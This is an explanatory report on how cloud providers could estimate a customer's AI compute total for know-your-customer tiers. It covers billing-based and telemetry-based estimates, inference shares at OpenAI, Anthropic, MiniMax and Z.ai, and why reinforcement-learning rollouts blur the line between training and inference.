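# Separating training from inference in a cloud customer's compute total

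## What a cloud customer's compute total measures

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computers in their data centres. Some of these computers hold accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. AI companies rent them both to build models and to run them. A provider knows from its billing how many accelerators each customer has rented and for how long, and can use this to estimate how much calculation the customer did. The customer total is the sum of that calculation over a set period, such as a year. On its own, it does not distinguish building a model from running one. Some policy proposals would use the total to decide how thoroughly a provider must check who a customer is and what the customer is doing.

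### Operations, accelerator-hours, training and inference

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Writers on AI policy often call it a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Large AI jobs need so many operations that totals appear as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 operations is a hundred million billion billion.

Cloud providers count compute in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. Converting hours into operations requires the chip's peak rate, which is the most operations it can perform in a second, and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak a job achieves. Utilisation is never close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint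 Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for training language models.

Training is computation that changes a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference.

Inference is computation that runs a model without changing its parameters, whatever the purpose. Inference that answers users or paying customers is usually called serving.

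### Why Egan and Heim proposed customer checks

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. The rules covered chips as physical goods, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one through the cloud, and no US rule required the provider to verify the renter's identity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted to close this gap without banning the rentals. They argued that a ban would make US providers lose market share and push China towards building its own capacity. They also thought renting was easier to control than exporting, because nobody can recall an exported chip, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time and can see how much computing each customer uses.

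They also had a domestic reason. Models trained with the most computation tend to be the most capable, so the government could use a record of the largest compute users to identify which companies it should talk to about safety. The record would also help officials check whether leading developers were keeping the voluntary commitments they had made that year.

The mechanism comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require a bank to identify its clients and their ultimate owners, assess the risk they present, look harder at the riskier ones and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers do much the same for any customer whose use passes a set number of operations. They chose that unit because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's code or data. As a starting threshold, they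 suggested the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models had used that much, and their developers could presumably afford to comply, since training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, a list of directors, personal details of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and an outline of what the computing is for. The provider would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and would report customers matching a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim proposed "light touch" identity checks for everyone else, which an earlier US executive order already envisaged for cloud customers in general. The scheme therefore has two due diligence tiers, which are bands of customers, set by compute use,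 who face the same depth of identity checks, questions and reporting as others in their band.

Since a customer's use builds up gradually, the provider would keep a running count, send warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim thought that most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more, because AI projects differ in size by orders of magnitude and very few developers work at the top of the range. This reasoning applies to development. They left large-scale inference outside the paper's scope, although they acknowledged that it can also need intensive computing power and that a provider cannot always tell whether a customer is doing development or inference.

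### Two estimates of the same budget

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Governing Through the Cloud* how a provider would count a customer's compute, and named the practice compute accounting. They multiply the rented hardware by the time the customer has it, and treat the result as a "compute budget" that the customer can use for any job. There are two ways to estimate this budget.

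The theoretical estimate uses billing records. The provider adds up the peak rates of all the accelerators in the machines it has assigned to the customer, then multiplies by the rental time and an assumed average utilisation. Every provider has the necessary records, and customers can hardly falsify them. There is also little doubt about which customer used the hours, because customers do not usually share an accelerator, as Heim and Egan (2023) note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, their comment to the US Department of Commerce. The method's weakness is that accelerators may not be working for all the time they are rented. A reserved cluster may stand idle over a weekend, and in very large clusters some hardware is nearly always broken. Erben and colleagues give an interval of about 30 minutes between hardware failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

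The empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. Accelerators contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and a provider with the right access can read these, along with how busy the chip's cores are and how much data moves in and out of its memory. A provider without access to the inside of the machine can still measure its power draw and the network traffic between machines. Power is a rough guide, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, and a provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues found that billing data and cluster-wide measurements are already in general collection, while only some providers collect the measurements from inside each machine. Customers could distort the hardware measurements by changing how their software runs, though probably at a cost in speed. (The same telemetry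 may help a provider tell training from inference, which is a separate problem from counting.)

### The formula and a worked example

Both estimates come down to one multiplication:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula to AI developers in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which at 50% utilisation is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The developer knows that all of those hours went into training, but a cloud provider that applies the formula to a customer's bill doesn't know whether all the billed hours did.

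Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 H100s for a year, which is 87.6 million accelerator-hours. The chip's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, a year has 31,536,000 seconds, and the provider assumes a utilisation of 34%:

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10^26 operations

The answer is 1.06 × 10^26 whether the customer spent the whole year training one model or answering users' questions at the same utilisation, because the multiplication doesn't depend on what the chips were doing.

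A 2023 US executive order set 10^26 operations as the level at which developers had to report a training run. A developer could reach that level in 90 days with about 38,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. In their comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan calculated that a 60-day run would need at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and that renting them would cost at least $350 million at then-current prices.

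Two of the inputs can change the answer considerably, and one is the peak rate. The figure of 989 trillion applies to numbers stored in 16 bits, which Erben and colleagues described in 2025 as the industry standard for training. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally whatever the precision, so the same rental could come to 2.1 × 10^26 operations. A bill does not show which format the customer used. The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists a 16-bit figure of 1,979 trillion, but this assumes "sparsity", a technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero so that the chip can skip them. According to a footnote, the figure for ordinary work is half as high.

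Utilisation matters about as much. The 10,000 chips would perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in the year at 20% utilisation and 1.9 × 10^26 at 60%. A provider that relies on billing records alone could therefore misestimate the total by nearly a factor of two in either direction, even before it tries to determine what the operations were for.

### An upper bound on any single job

A customer's compute total is the sum of the computation used by all the customer's jobs, so no single job can use more than the total. Heim and colleagues call total use "an upper bound for a single (unknown) workload", where a workload is any one computing job. They add that this makes compute accounting useful even when the provider doesn't know what the jobs are.

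If a customer's compute total stays below the threshold, the provider can rule out a training run above the threshold on its own machines in that period. Some customers may exceed the threshold without having done such a run. Heim and Egan therefore recommended total use as a "first filter" for finding large-scale users, followed by closer inspection.

However, the total is a guaranteed ceiling only if the provider does not underestimate utilisation. If the provider assumes 34% and an efficient developer achieves 60%, the developer will have performed about three-quarters more operations than the provider recorded. To be safe, the provider has to assume full utilisation, which for the 10,000 chips gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend counting at the peak rate of the smallest number format when a chip may be running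 jobs in several formats at once. With these assumptions, more customers who have not done a large training run will end up above the threshold.

The guarantee also covers only the computation that a customer buys from one provider under one name. A developer could divide a training run among several providers, open accounts under several company names, or do part of the work in its own data centre, much as some bank customers break up large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Heim and colleagues doubt that dividing a run would be practical at the largest scale. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the computation of the last. If the threshold were set just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies can supply that much. This argument is fairly persuasive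 for a run far above the threshold but much less so for one slightly above it, which could be split between two providers. As a partial remedy, they propose that providers also record each customer's rate of use, in operations per second. A developer who moved a run from one provider to the next would then still stand out at each of them, because the rate would be high even where the total was not.

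How much a provider learns from the bound depends on what else is in the total. Heim and colleagues illustrate the point with a single set of accelerators that could carry one training run, several smaller runs or the deployment of a finished model. With the 10,000 H100s from the example above, and the same utilisation throughout, the possibilities look like this:

| How the customer spends the year | Customer total (operations) | Largest training run (operations) |
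|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| Four equal training runs, one after another | 1.06 × 10^26 | 2.65 × 10^25 |
| One training run for a tenth of the year, then serving | 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Serving only | 1.06 × 10^26 | none |

All four customers would fall in the same due diligence tier. The total accurately measures training compute for the customer with one long run. It is ten times too high for the customer that trains for a tenth of the year, and for the customer that only serves models, the total is all inference.

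Some of this slack arises even at a company that only develops models. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that developers experiment and refine as they go, so total use may be two to four times the computation in the actual training run. A regulator could allow for that factor when setting the threshold. Serving is harder to allow for, because it grows with the number of users and has no natural end. Heim and Egan observed in their comment that a model with enough customers can take more computation to serve than to train.

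## How much of AI developers' compute goes to inference

If large cloud customers used most of their compute for inference, a due diligence tier based on customers' total compute would mainly pick out companies with popular products, whether or not they were building powerful models. Spending figures for a few AI developers allow a partial test of whether they do. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. At the four developers for which Epoch gives figures, inference accounted for between about 5% and 50% of compute spending in 2024 and 2025. Its share may since have risen above half at some of them. It is probably above half for many customers that do not develop models, though nobody seems to have measured this.

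### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the accelerators they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so their compute spending is close to what their cloud providers bill them.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that about $5 billion of this went to research and development. If both figures are right, about $1.8 billion, or roughly a quarter of the total, was left for inference. In 2025 OpenAI's cloud spending rose to $16.3 billion, of which Epoch attributes about $8 billion to research and development. By the same subtraction, inference spending rose to about $8.3 billion, more than four times the 2024 figure, while research spending grew by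 about 60%. Even with around a billion users, OpenAI was spending about as much on research as on inference.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split between research and inference from projections that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training models that year, which Epoch treats as all of Anthropic's research compute. Epoch derived the inference figure from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which imply that providing its products cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch assumes that all of this paid for inference. Some of it may have paid for other things, such as customer support, in which case the true figure is lower.

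The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute for 2025. That total also comes from The Information, so the match shows only that the figures are consistent with each other. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

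| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8.3 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

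MiniMax spent nearly three times its revenue on research compute, and Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue. Both had few paying users, so they needed little compute to serve them. A tier based on customers' total compute would work better for companies like these than for OpenAI, because most of the compute counted would at least be for development.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Anthropic grew so fast in 2026 that its 2025 split may already be out of date. Its October prospectus for a share sale showed that revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier, but compute and infrastructure expense rose less than fourfold, from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended prospectus in November added the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion,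 according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Josh You's analysis for Epoch, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

These totals combine training and inference. Epoch's method for 2025 would separate them, but it requires a gross margin. If the margin had still been 40% in the third quarter, inference would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the company spent on all its compute, so the margin must have risen. Inference would have cost $6.8 billion at a 60% margin, or about two-thirds of compute spending, and $3.4 billion at 80%, or about a third. Epoch uses a range of 40% to 80% for Anthropic's margin in a related calculation, so inference could account for anywhere from a third to nearly all of the total.

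Industry-wide figures do not show how much compute goes to inference either. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on the world's accelerators. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' combined peak rate for 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. This difference does not show a shift towards inference, because Li estimates what the chips could do if they ran agents, not how much of their time they spend running them. Each unit of peak computing power can now support about 1.8 times as much agent work as it could a year earlier, so a customer could serve many more users without a matching rise in its compute total.

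Demand may still push the inference share up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises a May 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer short of capacity has a reason to move chips from research to serving, but it also has a reason to keep training because its competitors will.

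### What research compute pays for

AI developers use most of their non-serving compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research compute with the cost of its final training runs, which produce the released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, tests of new ideas, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material that another model generates.

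The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch estimate that final runs cost about $500 million in 2024. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the share-listing documents and estimated the cost of final runs from the models each company had released. They looked at models released one quarter after each spending period, because a company pays for the computing some months before the release. They converted each model's operations into dollars with this formula:

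cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

Dividing the number of operations a model needed by the number each chip performs per hour gives the accelerator-hours. For example, a model that needed 10^24 operations, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 25% utilisation, would take about 1.12 million accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $2.2 million.

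Denain and Wu had to guess the utilisation and the hourly price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values from plausible ranges, mostly 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for price. They assumed a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and learns from their scores, but the article gives that range as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another.

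The MiniMax share is the least certain. One of its models, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch's table of company spending lists $142 million for just the last nine of those months. If the table is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year and its share is lower than 22.6%. Still, final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to reach half of research compute at any of the three companies.

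The ratio of research compute to final training runs matters for where a regulator sets a threshold. Measured in dollars, it was about ten at OpenAI, eight at Z.ai and four at MiniMax, compared with the two to four that Egan and Heim suggested. These ratios combine all the final runs in a period, so the gap between total compute and the largest single run is even wider. When inference is included, final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

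Some of this research compute is itself inference, such as generating synthetic data and rollouts (a model's attempts during reinforcement learning). Developers also increasingly use AI agents to do the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That presumably includes running both the agents and the experiments they start. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

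The spending figures therefore come closer to separating development from serving than training from inference. Counting all inference, not just serving, would make inference's share higher than the table shows, but no published figure gives the difference.

### Dollars, accelerator-hours and operations

All of these shares are shares of spending. A due diligence tier would use accelerator-hours or operations, and the shares would come out differently.

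Inference's share of a company's compute spending can differ from its share of accelerator-hours when the company pays different prices for different chips. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. If a company rents extra chips at short notice to serve a surge in users, inference will take a larger share of its bill than of its accelerator-hours. For example, if a customer spends half its budget on research at $2 an hour and half on inference at $3 an hour, inference takes 40% of the hours.

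The number of operations a chip performs in an hour depends on its utilisation, which Denain and Wu note is lower for inference than for training. If the research chips in this example reach 30% utilisation and the serving chips 15%, serving accounts for only 25% of the operations. Serving's share of this customer's total is therefore 50%, 40% or 25%, depending on the unit.

Inference's measured share also depends on how the provider counts compute. A provider that works from billing records and assumes the same utilisation for every hour would get 40%, while one that reads the counters inside the chips would get closer to 25%. The billing method overstates inference's share of operations because it assumes that serving uses the chips as fully as training does.

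Experiments also tend to have low utilisation, because chips sit idle between runs and while researchers fix failed jobs. Final training runs keep the hardware busier, so they account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If the rest of OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would still account for only about 17.5% of research operations, compared with 9.6% of research spending.

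Epoch also gives OpenAI's research share in chips, as about 900,000 of 1.74 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025. This unit weights each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch appears to have applied research's share of spending to the whole fleet, so the chip figure is not separate evidence on hours or operations.

### One company and several providers

The estimates cover whole companies, but a customer total covers only one company's use of one provider. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has used Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. A developer could do most of its training with one provider and most of its serving with another, and neither provider would see the company-wide split. For example, xAI used 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024 to train its Grok 2 model. If it did little else there, nearly all of its compute total at Oracle would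 have been for development.

Cloud providers also sell access to developers' models through their own services. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these services, which came to roughly 10% of its total in 2025, and the 40% inference share probably includes it. Microsoft, by contrast, pays for the computing when it sells access to OpenAI's models. Epoch estimates that this computing could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much to OpenAI's figures would raise its 2025 inference share from about 50% to about 60%. It belongs in an estimate of the compute used to serve OpenAI's models, but not in an estimate of what OpenAI uses as a Microsoft customer, because Microsoft doesn't bill OpenAI for it.

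Some large developers have almost no cloud customer total to examine. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use chips that their parent companies own, and so did xAI, now part of SpaceX, once it had built its own data centres. Customer checks at cloud providers would cover only what these companies rent from others. Meta began signing large cloud deals in late 2025 but was probably not using much of that capacity by the end of the year.

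### Customers that are not frontier developers

The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch lists some likely users of the rest, including smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and companies that use AI for images, biology, robotics or recommendations. Epoch does not estimate how these users divide their compute between training and serving.

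The case that a customer's compute is mostly inference is strongest for a company that builds its product on someone else's model. The company did not train the model, and adapting one usually takes little computation compared with running it for many users, so nearly all of its total should be inference. This conclusion rests on how such a business works, and no measurement confirms it. Running 10,000 H100s for a year produces about 10^26 operations and would cost about $175 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A company with a popular application could spend that much, and so reach a high tier, without training anything.

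By contrast, serving was a small part of compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, the only two smaller language model developers with published accounts in Epoch's data. This is a small sample, and both companies were at an early stage, with little revenue. Their inference shares would probably rise if they became popular.

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are harder to classify as mainly training or mainly inference. Meta trains large recommendation models on thousands of accelerators and uses the models to make trillions of recommendations a day. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that such systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's accelerators, but that figure covers both training and inference. A cloud customer with a similar business could have a large compute total from either one. The claim remains untested for such customers.

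### Serving by day and training off-peak

Fewer people use AI products at night than during the working day, so a developer can train models on chips that would otherwise be idle. Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars*. This evidence is thin because it concerns one company, and Axios does not report whether the same accelerators switch between training and inference or how much training Anthropic moves to off-peak hours.

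When the same chips are used for both training and inference, a provider cannot separate the two by labelling one cluster "training" and another "serving". If a cluster serves users for 16 hours a day at 10% utilisation and trains a model for the other 8 hours at 30%, serving takes two-thirds of the accelerator-hours, but training accounts for 60% of the operations. The provider would have to measure the cluster's activity hour by hour to calculate that split.

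## Where training ends and inference begins

A provider that measures a cluster hour by hour still needs a rule for which activity counts as training. The rule so far has been that computation counts as training if it changes a model's parameters. This works well for pre-training, in which a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, because nearly all of the computation goes into changing parameters.

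Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model must generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Generation changes no parameters, yet in several recent systems it takes up most of the accelerators' time. The distinction also matters legally because, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing compute thresholds impose duties for training but none for inference.

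### Three definitions

Computation could count as training because of its mechanism, its purpose or the recipient of its output.

Under the mechanism definition, only the work of updating a model's weights is training. This work consists of a forward pass, which runs an example through the model; a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error; and an optimiser step, which adjusts the weights.

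The purpose definition counts computation as training if it helps to make a model, so the term covers all development compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend a version of this for laws that apply to large developers. They would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, because a narrower rule would let developers understate a model's compute by leaving out essential work. They allow some exceptions, such as the computation behind free, openly available models that the developer builds on.

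Under the recipient definition, computation is training if its output stays with the developer, and inference if the output goes to users or customers. The spending figures for AI developers roughly follow this definition.

Heim and colleagues' scheme for providers sorts jobs into four stages: design, in which researchers try out ideas; training, by which they mean pre-training; enhancement, which includes reinforcement learning; and deployment, which they equate with inference. A rollout belongs to enhancement because it helps to improve the model, but it does not fit there neatly because the chips do the same kind of calculation as in deployment.

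The three definitions agree about pre-training and about answering a paying customer's question. They often disagree about other work, including distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher":

| Work | By mechanism | By purpose | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Inference | Training | Training |
| Generating synthetic data | Inference | Training | Training |
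| Distillation: running the teacher | Inference | Training | Training, if the developer runs its own teacher |
| Distillation: updating the student | Training | Training | Training |
| Evaluation | Inference | Training, perhaps with exemptions | Training |
| Failed training experiments | Training | Training | Training |
| Internal research agents | Inference | Depends on the research | Training |
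| User conversations later used for training | Inference | Unclear | Inference |

### The reinforcement-learning cycle

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of four steps, described in the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026).

The model first generates rollouts, usually several attempts at each task in a batch. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a workload in which Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, made eight attempts at each of 800 maths problems. The attempts averaged about 39,000 tokens, so the model generated roughly 250 million tokens for a single training step.

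Next, the system scores the attempts. It may check an answer against a known solution, run the code that the model wrote, or ask another model to act as judge. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

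The third step, the update, is the only one that is weight-update work. The system runs the attempts through the model again and adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Finally, the system copies the new parameters back to the accelerators that generate, and the cycle starts again. In the system that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the generators then recalculate their stored intermediate results to match the new parameters, which adds a little more inference. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that skipping this recalculation and letting the generators continue without a pause could make generation up to four times faster without reducing accuracy.

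A developer can run generation and updates on the same accelerators or on separate ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek alternates between the two on the same accelerators, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Once enough finished attempts have accumulated, an update interrupts any generation still in progress. The training software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) requires separate pools of accelerators when generation and updates run at the same time. The generators then pause only to install new parameters.

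When generation and training use separate pools of accelerators, most of the accelerators may never run a backward pass. They may run ordinary serving software instead. The generators in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) are standard servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service. Gholipour and colleagues note that a reinforcement-learning system has the whole batch of tasks in advance, and what matters most is when the last attempt finishes, while a commercial service has to answer each user as requests come in. But generating a token takes the same calculation in both cases.

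### Generation's share of operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, with 2N for the forward pass and about 4N for the backward pass. The backward pass takes more because it calculates how the error depends both on each parameter and on the output of each earlier layer. The optimiser step adds little because it happens once per batch instead of once per token.

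A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N is the number used per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23.4 billion per token. Generating a token therefore takes about 47 billion operations, and training on one takes about 140 billion.

Let k be the fraction of generated tokens that go into updates. For each token generated, the system performs 2N operations of generation and, on average, 6Nk of updating:

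generation's share of operations = 2N ÷ (2N + 6Nk) = 2 ÷ (2 + 6k)

If the system learns from every token, k is 1 and generation accounts for 25% of operations. If it learns from only a quarter of them, the share rises to 57%.

Several things can bring k below 1. If all eight attempts in the example had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them, but the system would still have used compute to generate them. Some systems also discard attempts that come from too old a version of the model. Gholipour and colleagues list one method, MoPPS, that predicts which tasks will be uninformative and skips them. It reduced rollouts by 75% to 79% with similar or better results. A developer who generated all of those rollouts and threw away the uninformative ones might therefore have a k of around a quarter. But some systems train on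 old attempts again, which raises k and can push it above 1.

The formula also leaves out some of the inference in a step. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on AI infrastructure, includes reinforcement-learning tasks in which an older or fixed copy of the model also processes the attempts, to limit how far the new model drifts. This takes another 2N operations per token. With k at 1, inference is then 4N of every 10N operations, or 40%, and a judge model would add more inference.

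### Why generation takes a larger share of accelerator-hours

Generation, like serving, has lower utilisation than weight updates, which raises its share of accelerator-hours. This is mainly because generation is limited by how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, while updating is limited by how fast it can calculate (*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, 2026).

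A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* calculated how large matrices must be to keep Nvidia's H200 busy. The chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can move only 4.8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it must do about 208 operations per byte to avoid waiting for data. Multiplying two square matrices with x rows takes 2x³ operations and moves 6x² bytes, which is x/3 operations per byte, so x must be at least about 600.

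This is easy in an update, because the system already has the full text of every attempt and can process thousands of tokens together. In generation, the model has to produce each token before starting the next, so each attempt normally supplies only one token at a time, and the system would need to work on about 600 attempts at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each group of parameters may receive only 1/8 to 1/32 of the tokens, which raises the requirement to roughly 5,000 to 19,000 attempts.

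Memory makes that difficult. According to Qin and colleagues, the stored intermediate results for one attempt can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes as the text gets longer, so fewer attempts fit on a chip. The attempts also differ greatly in length, so chips with short ones finish early and wait. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) monitored 64 chips training a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

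Dividing operations by utilisation gives a quantity proportional to accelerator-hours. Suppose that utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for updates. These figures are only illustrative, although 40% is in the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues gave for training language models. Generation then takes 2N ÷ 0.10 = 20N, and updating takes 6Nk ÷ 0.40 = 15Nk:

generation's share of accelerator-hours = 20 ÷ (20 + 15k)

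| | Learning from every token (k = 1) | Learning from a quarter of tokens (k = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation's share of operations | 25% | 57% |
| Generation's share of accelerator-hours | 57% | 84% |

The 57% figure appears twice because generating at a quarter of the utilisation has the same effect on the share as training on a quarter of the tokens.

### Measured shares

Published measurements mostly fall within this range. When the same accelerators alternate between generation and training, generation's share of the time is also its share of accelerator-hours. Qin and colleagues measured this share for three models. When a developer uses separate pools, the equivalent figure is the share of accelerators assigned to generation. The Beam and Olmo 3 reports give enough detail to calculate it, as do *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which covers a model that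 operates a computer from screenshots.

| Model and task | Accelerators | Generation's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, maths | 256 H800s | 87% of time | Qin and colleagues |
| Moonlight, maths | 32 H800s | 84% of time | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, reasoning about images and text | 128 H800s | 63% of time | Qin and colleagues |
| Beam, coding and other agent tasks | about 10,500 GB300s | 80% to 84% of chips | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
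| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 9 H100 machines | 78% of chips | *Olmo 3* |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning | 28 H100 machines | 71% of chips | *Olmo 3* |
| Instella-MoE, following instructions | 24 accelerators | 67% of chips | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| Qwen-CUA, computer use | 512 H200s | 50% of chips | *Qwen-CUA* |

Six of the eight shares lie between 57% and 84%, but this doesn't mean that the assumed utilisations are right. For Kimi-K2, generation took 8.7 times as long as updating. If the system learned from every token, utilisation (counting idle chips) must have been about 26 times higher during updates than during generation. With updates at 40%, generation would have been at only about 1.5%, or about 6% if the system learned from a quarter of the tokens. The assumed 10% may therefore be too high for models that write very long answers.

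The proportion of chips can also understate generation's share of the useful work. In the larger Olmo 3 run, 20 machines generated and eight updated, but the updating machines spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. If only their working time counts, the ratio of generation to updating is 20 to 2, and generation's share is 91%. The Olmo 3 paper gives a ratio of about five to one, which the machine counts and waiting time do not fully support.

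Longer answers increase generation's share. He and colleagues trained 32-billion-parameter models with answers capped at 16,000 tokens, and generation took 91% of the time for maths and 84% for code. With a cap of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure, 70% of computing resources, with the same 16,000-token cap, so the cap alone does not determine the share. The share can also change during a run as answers get longer. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

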